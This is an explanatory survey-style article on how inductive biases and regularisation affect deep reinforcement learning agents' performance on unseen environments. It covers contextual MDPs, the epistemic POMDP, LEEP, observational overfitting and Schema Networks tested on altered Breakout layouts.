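# Inductive biases and regularisation in deep reinforcement learning: what tests on unseen environments show

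## Training on some environments and testing on others

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and observes what changed. Over many repetitions, it learns to take the actions that bring more reward. Deep RL uses a neural network to choose the actions, which lets the agent work from raw images and other large inputs.

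Deep reinforcement learning (RL) agents can master a video game and then fail at a slightly altered version of it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that master ten levels of a game and often "fail catastrophically" at the eleventh. Researchers have tried two broad remedies that did not originate in RL. One is to build assumptions into the network, such as that a scene consists of objects. The other is to constrain the network during training so that memorising is harder. Whether either remedy works depends a good deal on how the test environments differ from the training ones, and papers use phrases like "slightly altered" for very different tests.

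### Agent, policy and return

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a|s): the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Cobbe and colleagues set the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.999 because a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level of their game. A reward 500 steps away then keeps about 60 per cent of its value.

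Three training algorithms recur in the experiments. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, which trains a network on random samples of stored experience to estimate the return from each action, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel and trains both a policy and an estimate of the return from each state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting experience and using it for several rounds of policy updates. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20 per cent, before the next collection.

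For years, most researchers tested deep RL algorithms on the same game they had trained them on. In supervised learning, by contrast, where a network learns from labelled examples, researchers always hold some examples back for testing. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that testing on the training game explains why RL researchers seldom used regularisation, which reduces overfitting but shows no benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

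### A family of environments

To test an agent on something new, an experimenter needs several environments and a way of stating how they are related. The usual tool is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. The contextual version adds a context *c*, which takes a value at the start of an episode (one play of the game) and keeps it until the episode ends. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

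M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c))

S′ is the set of underlying states, A the actions, O the possible observations, R the reward function, T the transition rule and C the set of contexts. The function φ determines what the agent sees in a given state and context, p(s′|c) is the distribution of starting states in context *c*, and p(c) is the frequency of each context. The full state is the pair (s′, c), and T assigns probability zero to any step that would change *c*. The context may affect the starting state, the physics, the rewards and the appearance of the environment. Only the set of actions is the same in every context.

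The experimenter then picks two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. The agent trains on C_train, and its score is its average return on C_test. Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot because the agent gets no training on the test contexts, although a policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour within a single episode.

In Procgen, a suite of sixteen simple arcade-style games, the context is a random seed from which a program generates a level's layout, textures and object positions. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard protocol, training on levels 0 to 199 of each game and testing on an unlimited supply of levels from 200 onwards. In a physics simulator, the context might instead be a friction coefficient. Outside simulation, Kirk and colleagues treat each medical patient as a context,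 since patients respond differently to the same treatment and a treatment policy has to work on patients it was not trained on.

Experimenters can choose how far the test contexts lie from the training contexts if the context is a measurable quantity such as friction, but not if it is a seed. Seeds have no meaningful order, so level 201 is no closer to level 200 than level 9,000 is. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates the transition and reward functions as linear around one training context and generates extra data for nearby contexts, which would make no sense for seeds.

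The agent may or may not observe the context, such as a robot's friction coefficient. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts earlier experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which giving the agent direct access to the context did not always help.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap of a policy is its average return on the training contexts minus its average return on the test contexts:

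GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

In CoinRun, a game by Cobbe and colleagues, the agent runs past obstacles to a single coin, the only source of reward, so a score out of 100 amounts to the percentage of levels solved. A small network trained on 100 levels scored 99.45 on those levels and 66.79 on new ones, a gap of 32.66. When trained on 16,000 levels, the same network scored 89.24 and 87.58, a gap of 1.66. The gap narrowed by 31 points, but only about 21 of those came from better play on new levels. The rest came from worse play on the training levels, so the gap is hard to interpret without the test score.

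An agent can have a generalisation gap near zero without having learned anything. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random learns nothing from the training levels, so its expected return is the same on the training and test levels if one generator produced both. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) ran a random policy on the Procgen game Heist and recorded 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a difference that can easily arise by chance over a few hundred episodes.

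### Kinds of shift

Suppose an agent trains in a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. In each training environment, either friction or gravity is set between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1, so the agent never trains with low friction and low gravity together. Kirk and colleagues use this example to distinguish three kinds of test.

| Test settings (friction, gravity) | Kind of shift | Relation to training |
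|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Interpolation | Within the combinations that training covered |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | Recombination | Each value occurred in training, but never with the other |
| (0.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.5) | Extrapolation | At least one value lies outside the trained range |

Kirk and colleagues call recombination "combinatorial interpolation". How hard a test is depends on the training set as well as the test point. If friction and gravity had varied at the same time in training, the agent could have learned that they are independent, and (0.5, 0.5) would be an easier test.

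Some settings, such as colour schemes and game modes, have no order, so no value lies between two others. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered scale to be the easiest test, followed by unseen combinations of unordered values, then extrapolation along an ordered scale, and finally entirely new unordered values. They see no reason to expect a standard RL policy to behave correctly when a test involves extrapolation, since nothing in its training determined what it should do there.

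New Procgen levels are hard to classify under this scheme, because a test level might contain a familiar arrangement or an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts, and we cannot tell which from its seed. The training and test levels come from the same generator, so the test resembles an ordinary supervised-learning test, in which both sets are drawn from a single distribution. A good score on new levels is evidence that the agent has not merely memorised its training set, but it is weak evidence about recombination and even weaker evidence about extrapolation.

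The scheme so far concerns where the test values lie. A separate matter is which part of the environment they alter. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, define a purely visual change as one that affects only the rendering: the background, the lighting or the look of the character may differ, while the transition rule and the rewards stay fixed. Write ξ for the visual settings and O_ξ(o|s) for the probability that state *s* produces image *o*. A policy that reacts to the current image then behaves, as a function of the true state, like

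π_ξ(a|s) = Σₒ π(a|o) · O_ξ(o|s)

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running the policy under new graphics yields exactly the same distribution of states and actions as running another policy, π_ξ, in the unchanged game. Changing how the scenery looks is therefore equivalent to changing the agent's behaviour. Ideally, the agent should act in every state as it did before, and a network that ignores the scenery will do this.

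Ignoring a change in the physics may not work, because the old behaviour may now be wrong. A robot that has become heavier, for example, may need more force to make the same movement. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO performed steadily in its training environment but scored consistently low in unseen ones with altered mass, friction or gravity.

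Visual changes have received more attention than physical ones. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state (the layout of a level, for instance), 29 the appearance, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. This is partly because rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

### A new level or a new task

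The meaning of "task" varies in this literature. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses the word interchangeably with "context", so an unseen task there can be another maze from the generator that produced the training mazes, with the same goal and rules but a different layout of walls.

An unseen task can also be a different job. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) tests trained policies on unseen tasks from Meta-World, a suite of jobs for a simulated robot arm. Most of the methods compared did well on the original task and worse on the unseen ones. The performance of the paper's own method dropped the least, but it dropped considerably more without the method's "subtask prior", which describes pieces of a job by a verb and a noun and so captures what different jobs have in common. Some help of this kind is hard to avoid, because, as Kirk and colleagues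 note, a policy often needs an indication of the new goal when the goal changes. Otherwise, no single policy could solve all the contexts.

In a case between these two, the goal stays the same but the rules change. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used the game modes built into Atari 2600 cartridges for human players. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. One mode adds buses and speeds up the traffic, and a higher difficulty setting sends the chicken back to the start after a collision instead of knocking it back one lane. A mode of Breakout hides the bricks until the ball strikes them. A person would recognise each variant as the same game. Because the variants combine changes in appearance with changes in dynamics, an agent's failure is harder to diagnose than in a test that alters a single setting.

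### Inductive bias and regularisation

A finite set of training levels never determines a policy completely. In Freeway, an agent that crosses the road by watching for cars and one that has memorised a sequence of moves can earn the same return in training. An inductive bias is an assumption, built into the model or its training, that makes some of these solutions more likely to be learned than others. Kirk and colleagues give the very simple example of removing colour from the images before the network receives them, when colour will differ at test time and has no bearing on the task. More ambitious biases give the network a structure suited to objects or to relations between them.

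Regularisation is a change to training that discourages complex or memorised solutions without encoding knowledge of the task. One could also call it an inductive bias towards simplicity. In practice, it differs from a bias such as removing colour because a designer can penalise large weights without knowing anything about the game, but must know that colour is irrelevant before removing it.

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, is that penalty. In supervised learning, with *m* examples and network weights θ, Farebrother and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

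(λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/m) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

The sum measures the network's average error, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much large weights add to the loss relative to errors. In RL the experimenter adds the same penalty to the loss of DQN or PPO.

Dropout switches off random units of the network during training. Each unit's output *h* becomes *m·h*, where *m* is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, and is redrawn on each pass. Since any unit may be switched off, the network cannot depend on just a few of them, which makes memorising the training set harder.

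Batch normalisation rescales each value x inside the network to x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the current training batch. Implementations also add a learned scale and offset. At test time, Cobbe and colleagues replace the batch statistics with a moving average from training. The method counts as a regulariser because an image's internal values depend slightly on the other images in its batch, which adds a little noise.

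Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its observations. Cobbe and colleagues cover several rectangles of each image with random colours, a modified form of a technique called Cutout. The alteration must not change the correct action. Mirroring a CoinRun level would not work, for example, because the coin would then lie to the left. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can regard augmentation either as extra data or as a way of teaching the network to give the same output for an image and its altered copy.

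An information bottleneck limits how much the network's internal code Z retains about the observation O. Training adds a penalty β·I(Z; O), where the mutual information I(Z; O) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. This penalty discourages the network from keeping details that do not help it earn reward.

Randomness in the choice of actions can also act as a regulariser. Mnih and colleagues add an entropy bonus β·H(π(·|s)) to the objective to stop the agent from settling too early on a poor deterministic policy. The bonus is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Cobbe and colleagues varied the size of this bonus to test its effect on performance in new levels, and in a separate experiment replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones.

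### Where these remedies belong

Kirk and colleagues sort methods by how they deal with the difference between training and test contexts. Some methods make training more like the test, through data augmentation, domain randomisation (varying the simulator's settings during training) or the automatic generation of new levels. Others accept the difference and prepare the policy for it, through inductive biases, regularisation, invariances learned from several contexts, or adaptation during an episode. Kirk and colleagues advise encoding a specific bias when one knows what will change, and using standard regularisation otherwise.

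The reasoning behind both groups applies almost unchanged to an image classifier, which also receives inputs unlike those in its training set, so inductive biases, regularisation and augmentation count as remedies that RL shares with supervised learning. Kirk and colleagues put problems specific to RL in a separate group. The agent's data shift as its policy changes, and it has to explore to get any data. Remedies for these problems, such as copying a trained policy into a newly initialised network or training separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, are a different subject.

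Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead classifies methods by what they modify during training: the observations, the rewards, the transitions, the policy's choice of actions, or only the training algorithm. Augmentation alters the observations, while weight decay alters only the algorithm. This classification helps in guessing what a method might be good for. An augmentation that recolours images targets changes of colour, for example, while weight decay has no particular target. Researchers have mostly tested methods on the kinds of change they target. In Kirk and colleagues' catalogue, every data-augmentation method had been tested with changed observations and two had also been tested with changed starting states, but none had been tested with changed dynamics or rewards.

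## What theory says about remedies

### Why no bias helps everywhere

Suppose an agent must choose between a red door and a blue door, one of which hides a reward. In every training level, the red door is on the left and the reward is behind it. An agent that opens the red door and an agent that opens the left door both score 1 on every level, and more training on the same levels will not separate them. At test time the red door is on the right, and the reward could be behind either the red door or the left door.

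| Policy | Training | World A: reward behind the red door | World B: reward behind the left door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the red door | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A designer could remove colour from the images so that the network can use only position. This bias guarantees the point in world B but forfeits it in world A. If the two worlds are equally likely, each policy averages 0.5, the same as an agent that tosses a coin.

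This is a small case of a "no free lunch" result. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by counting. Of all the rules that assign one of *k* answers to each of *n* inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ still fit after the learner has seen the answers to *m* inputs. At any unseen input, each possible answer is given by the same number of these remaining rules, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹. With two door layouts, two possible answers and one layout seen, two rules remain, one for each world.

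The past success of simple rules cannot by itself justify preferring them. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a learner that sees 4 paired with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11, in arithmetic modulo 19. The rules f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) both fit these pairs, but for the input 0 the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Most people prefer the first rule because simple rules have worked before. However, the same counting argument applies to a series of learning problems, because the answers to earlier problems do not logically constrain the answer to the next one.

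The argument rules out a bias or regulariser that improves generalisation on every conceivable test. One could still help on most of the tests people will run, because the argument weights every conceivable rule equally and real environments may not be spread so evenly. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves defend a bias towards short programs, given the information the learner already has. But this bias is incomputable in its ideal form and would not obviously favour colour over position.

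Kirk and colleagues expect only "some analogy" of the theorem to hold for RL, and offer no proof. They conclude that any method needs a further assumption, stated or not, about how the training and test levels are related. One possible assumption is that the same generator produced both. If that generator sometimes puts the red door on the right, a large enough training set will contain such a level and break the tie.

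### Uncertainty about the level

The door agent could open only one door. If it can try again, it can succeed whichever world it is in by opening the red door first and, if it finds nothing, opening the other. But training gives it no incentive to learn this, because the red door is always the right one in training.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) build a theory on this point in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters, either by reading a map or by peeking through windows. Peeking works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, peeking works better unless the robot can read more than 95 per cent of new maps correctly.

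Ghosh and colleagues also ran an experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses the label of a picture, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When DQN's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit. Two variants, one guessing at random after a first mistake and the other working through the labels in order of likelihood, matched DQN in training and did better on the new pictures.

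The formal version starts from the agent's beliefs. Let D be the evidence from the training levels and P(M|D) the probability, given that evidence, that M is the true environment. Now imagine a game in which each episode secretly draws one M from this distribution and keeps it until the end. The agent sees the current state but not which M it is in. A decision process with hidden information of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP because what is hidden is something the agent failed to learn. The return of a policy in this game is

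J(π) = E_{M∼P(M|D)} [J_M(π)]

They prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided the true environment comes from the prior distribution behind P. So an agent trained on few levels faces a partly hidden problem on a new one, even if the screen shows everything relevant, as the zoo map does.

The agent sees a new picture and assigns probabilities p(y) of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three labels. A memoryless policy guesses each label *y* with a fixed probability π(y), so if *y* is correct, it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. Its expected number of guesses is therefore Σ p(y)/π(y).

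| Strategy | Guess probabilities | Expected guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite | 1, 0, 0 | Infinite: half the time it never ends |
| Favourite with a little noise | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 10.6 |
| Uniformly at random | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 |
| In proportion to belief | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 3 |
| In proportion to the square root of belief | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 2.90 |
| Eliminate wrong guesses, most likely label first | Depends on past guesses | 1.7 |

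Without memory of earlier guesses, the expected number of guesses is Σ p(y)/π(y), where p(y) is the belief in label y and π(y) is the probability of guessing it. Guessing in proportion to belief makes every term 1, so the sum equals the number of labels, the same as for uniform guessing. Minimising the sum while the probabilities add up to 1 makes p(y)/π(y)² the same for every label, so the best π(y) is proportional to √p(y). Elimination, which tries the labels from most to least likely, takes an average of 0.5·1 + 0.3·2 + 0.2·3 = 1.7 guesses, but the policy must remember which labels it has tried.

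Weight decay or augmentation may make the first guess right more often. Neither gives the agent a reason to change a wrong one. An entropy bonus does make the policy more random, and the table shows why this can help on unseen levels. (Whether sampling actions beats taking the most probable one in practice is a question for the audits discussed later.)

A regulariser that only smooths the policy can hurt performance because it adds randomness even where the agent is sure. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a maze that forks repeatedly and has its goal at either the far left or the far right, with equal probability. A wrong exit sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps to that side, so it finds the goal on half its attempts. If a policy instead has at least a 10 per cent chance of straying at every fork, it succeeds on at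 most 7 per cent of its attempts in a maze with 20 forks. A fully deterministic policy also fails, because it never finds the goal in one of the two possible mazes.

Acting optimally in most possible environments is not enough either. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99 per cent of them and −200 in the rest. Always taking it is optimal with 99 per cent probability, but the average reward is −1.01 per step.

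### LEEP

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), tries to put the randomness where the uncertainty is. It trains four policies with PPO, each on its own sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined one:

π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σ_b maxᵢ πᵢ(b|s)

If two members give "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and "right" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the combined policy goes left with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. If both give "left" 0.9, the combined probability stays at 0.9. Disagreement between the members thus serves as a proxy for the agent's uncertainty.

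With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the members worked worse than taking the maximum.

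These results give the theory limited support. Ghosh and colleagues chose four games already known to have a large gap, and tuned the penalty on one of them. They acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate a distribution over environments. LEEP's combined policy also has no memory, so in the guessing game it could reach 2.90 guesses at best, not 1.7.

The theory matters most when the agent can notice its mistakes and recover from them. If the first wrong move ends the episode, as a fall into a pit might, the best policy is to choose the action most likely to be right, as in supervised learning. Testing possibilities also takes time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which applies the epistemic POMDP to learning from recorded data, lists the time spent exploring at test time as one of the formulation's drawbacks.

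### Memorising the scenery

An agent can learn to rely on features of its training levels that fail on new ones. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent trained on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog attended to the timer and scoreboard, which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

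They call this observational overfitting and study it by holding the game fixed and changing only what the agent sees. Each observation combines a part f(s) that depends on the state *s* in the same way in every level, such as the character and the monsters, with a part g_θ(s) that depends on it differently in each level θ, such as the background. In the simplest version everything is linear: the agent sees W_c·s and W_θ·s side by side, where W_θ is a random matrix for each level and both matrices preserve all the information in *s*. If the best action is P·s, then on a single training level the policy

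a = α·P·W_cᵀ(W_c·s) + (1−α)·P·W_θᵀ(W_θ·s)

is perfect for every α, because each product WᵀW is the identity. This is the door problem again, with a continuous range of tied solutions. On a new level the second term turns into noise, and only α = 1 remains correct. For a one-step version of this problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the level-specific part, so a generalisation gap must appear.

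In the linear experiments, both extra layers and extra width narrowed the gap, and the final policy had smaller weights overall. This happened even though extra linear layers do not enlarge the set of policies a network can represent, since a product of matrices is another matrix. Researchers call such an effect implicit regularisation, meaning that training favours simpler solutions without an added penalty.

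The evidence beyond the linear case is more mixed. On simulated control tasks, width and depth often helped, but the effect depended on the task and the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers). Song and colleagues also showed agents only the level-specific part of the observation, so that they could score well only by memorising. On a linear control task, a small image network called NatureCNN memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, memorised 2 but not 5, and a still deeper version could not memorise 2.

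The three networks have about 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 weights, so depth and shortcut connections are likelier explanations for this than size. Song and colleagues also trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training but between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels, and a 152-layer network did no better than a 50-layer one of the same family. The lowest score went to a network that applied attention to raw pixels. Existing formulas from supervised learning could not explain the pattern. Several predicted that the gap between training and new levels would grow as layers were added, but the measured gap shrank. Song and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to Q-learning, the family of algorithms that includes DQN.

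Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary evidence for a related effect. Double descent is a pattern in which performance on new data improves, worsens as the network begins to fit its training data exactly, and then improves again. They found this pattern over the course of training, and the second improvement coincided with a lasting fall in the policy's entropy. They take this as a sign that large networks regularise themselves, though so far it is only a correlation. The fall in entropy is also in some tension with the epistemic POMDP, in which a good policy stays random wherever the agent is unsure.

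### Memorising the level

An agent could still recognise a level by its layout if the scenery were hidden. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) treats each training level as a fixed function from sequences of actions to outcomes, so the same moves always produce the same result. An agent that recognises the level can then behave like a speedrunner, who takes a running jump because they already know there is no hazard where they will land.

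They illustrate this with ten slot machines, one of which pays out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The best general policy always plays the first machine and wins an average of 0.6 per play. But if the "level" is a single recorded series of outcomes, then on 99.6 per cent of plays at least one machine pays out, and an agent that memorises which one can score close to 1 on that recording. On a fresh series, the memorised choices win only about 0.43 per play. Training the agent to maximise reward still favours them over the general policy.

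Bertran and colleagues bound the average difference between a policy's value on its training levels and its value on all levels:

E|V_train − V_all| ≤ √( (2C²/N) · I(levels; π) )

Here N is the number of training levels, C the width of the range of possible values, and I(levels; π) the mutual information between the set of training levels and the learned policy. The bound gives a reason to limit how much a network retains about its training levels, but it is very loose. In CoinRun with a reward of 10 for the coin and 500 training levels, it guarantees an average difference of at most 1 only if the policy contains no more than 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) of information about which levels it trained on. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can store far more. Even a tight bound would limit only the gap, which is also small for a random policy.

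One remedy divides the training levels among ten policies that share most of their network, and collects all experience with the average of the ten, so a trick that works on only a few levels is seldom used. On new CoinRun levels it scored 8.23 out of 10, compared with 7.47 for a baseline with batch normalisation alone, 7.49 with weight decay added, and 7.99 with both weight decay and Cutout added. An agent trained on unlimited levels scored 9.05. On training levels that both it and the baseline solved, it took an average of 4.65 more steps, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps, which is consistent with speedrunning by the baseline. The analysis behind the remedy assumes that levels are deterministic and that the same generator produces the training and test levels, so it offers no guarantee when the physics changes.

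### Guarantees for particular shifts

More recent theory obtains guarantees by stating exactly how the test levels may differ. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the test levels are symmetric copies of the training levels, such as rotations. They copy a trained policy into N new networks and average them. The resulting loss of return at test is at most a constant times

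κ·C₁ + C₂/√N

where κ measures how far the rotations seen in training are from covering all possible rotations, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the networks and the data. In a simulated robot-arm task, single copied networks scored about 1.17 in training however many rotations they saw. At test they scored 0.39 after training on two rotations, 0.78 after four and 1.11 after eight. With four rotations, averaging 100 networks raised the test score to 0.98.

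The proof requires infinitely wide networks and an environment in which small differences between states do not grow much from step to step. Few games meet the second condition, since a jump a pixel too short can end in a pit. Averaging copied policies still helped in Four Rooms, a grid maze without the required symmetry, which suggests that the method can help even where the theorem does not apply. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* instead assumes that the physics and rewards vary smoothly with the context, and its experiments use environments where they do.

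Extrapolation to larger tasks needs a stronger bias. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent is told only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is then tested from much farther away. An agent that treats every history of moves and signals as a separate case will keep meeting histories it never saw in training, whereas an agent that reduces each history to one of eight directions of travel can use what it learned near the goal at any distance.

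Mustakim and Lehnert bound the loss at test by two errors, one from grouping histories that call for different actions into the same abstract state, and the other from learning with limited experience. Using fewer abstract states reduces the second error. The result covers only changes in starting points, with the rules, rewards and observations held fixed. It also takes the abstraction as given and leaves open how an agent could learn one by trial and error.

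## Schema Networks tested on changed layouts of Breakout

In the game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. Hitting a brick earns points and dropping the ball loses them. The ball rebounds from a brick in the same way wherever the brick is, and *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent built around regularities of this kind. The agent learns short rules about how neighbouring objects affect each other. It uses these rules, rather than a trained policy, to plan a way to the next reward in whatever layout it faces.

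### Entities and schemas

A Schema Network takes a list of entities as input rather than an image. In the Breakout experiments, each pixel of each object was a separate entity with 53 yes-or-no attributes showing what it belonged to: 21 for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, and one each for walls and the ball. Kansky and colleagues assume that a separate vision system finds and tracks the entities.

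A schema is a rule with a list of conditions on an entity and its neighbours, and sometimes an action *a*. When all the conditions hold at one time step, the schema is active and predicts that some attribute will be on, or that a reward will arrive, at the next:

φ = AND(α₁, α₂, …, α_H, a)

A schema's conditions refer to relative positions, such as "the pixel above", so a schema learned in one corner of the screen applies everywhere else.

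An effect may have several causes. The ball can hit a brick from below or from the side, for example, and each case has its own schema. The network joins all the schemas for one attribute with an OR:

α(t+1) = OR(φ₁, …, φ_Q, Λ)

The last term, Λ, is the self-transition. It keeps an object where it is when no schema predicts that it will move:

Λ = AND(¬φ₁, …, ¬φ_k, α(t))

Without self-transitions, the paddle would disappear from the model's predictions whenever the player stopped moving it.

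### Learning one schema by hand

The learner describes each position and its surroundings at each moment as a row of ones and zeros, then searches for schemas that predict what comes next. The four rows below are a simplified example that leaves out the ball's direction, which a real schema would also need.

| Moment | Ball here | Brick above | Red brick above | Action "left" | Reward next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
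| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let *x* be the four conditions in one row and *w* a candidate schema, with a 1 for each condition it requires. Then (1 − x)·w counts the required conditions that are missing, and the schema is active when this count is 0.

The learner picks a reward that no schema predicts yet, say the one after moment 1. The new schema cannot require "left", because the player did not press left at that moment. It must be inactive at moment 4, when no reward followed, so it has to require the ball. It must also be inactive at moment 3, so it has to require either a brick above or a red brick above. Requiring red would miss the reward after moment 2, which leaves

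ball here AND brick above → reward

A second step removes any unnecessary conditions from the schema, but in this case there are none. The learner then repeats the procedure for any rewards still unexplained. Searching over ones and zeros is hard in general, so Kansky and colleagues let the entries of *w* take any value between 0 and 1. Each step then becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently, and most solutions still consisted of ones and zeros.

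This greedy search is an approximate way to minimise

(1/D)·|y − ŷ| + C·|W|

where D is the number of rows, |y − ŷ| the number of wrong predictions, |W| the total number of conditions in all the schemas, and C the cost of each condition. With no schemas, the example costs 2/4 = 0.5, because the model misses two rewards in four rows. The schema above costs 2C. Two schemas that memorise the rewards separately, one adding "red" and the other "left", also make no mistakes but cost 6C. The second term is therefore a regulariser, though in practice Kansky and colleagues just capped the number of schemas.

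The result depends on moment 2. Without it, "ball here AND red brick above" would fit just as well, and nothing in the method could decide between the two, which is the same problem as with the red door and the left door.

### Planning backwards from a reward

To choose its actions, the agent applies its schemas to every position over the next T frames, which produces a graph connecting current objects and possible actions to future rewards. Each connection either allows or forbids a combination of values. All allowed futures count as equally probable, so finding the most probable future that contains a reward reduces to finding out whether any allowed future contains one. The agent uses max-product belief propagation, a standard method for this kind of graph, to pass messages forward in time and mark the rewards that might be reachable.

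The planner takes the earliest of these rewards, assumes that it happens and works back through its causes. Suppose a brick is to break at frame 20. The ball must be just below it at frame 19, so it must leave the paddle at, say, frame 8. The paddle must be there by then, which requires pressing "left" from frame 5 to frame 7. Some chains turn out to be impossible because the forward pass can rely on an object being in two places at once. The planner then tries another cause of the same event and, if none works, another reward. It also rules out as many penalties as it can, and it plans again after acting.

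### Scores on the altered games

Kansky and colleagues trained Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of Mini Breakout and A3C on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. They then tested both on four variants without further training. In "offset paddle", the paddle is a few pixels higher. "Middle wall" adds an obstacle that the agent has to aim around. In "random target", a hit destroys a whole block of bricks, which reappears somewhere else. "Juggling" has three balls and no bricks, so the best possible score is zero, according to *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the code released by Kansky and colleagues' company, Vicarious.

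| Game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

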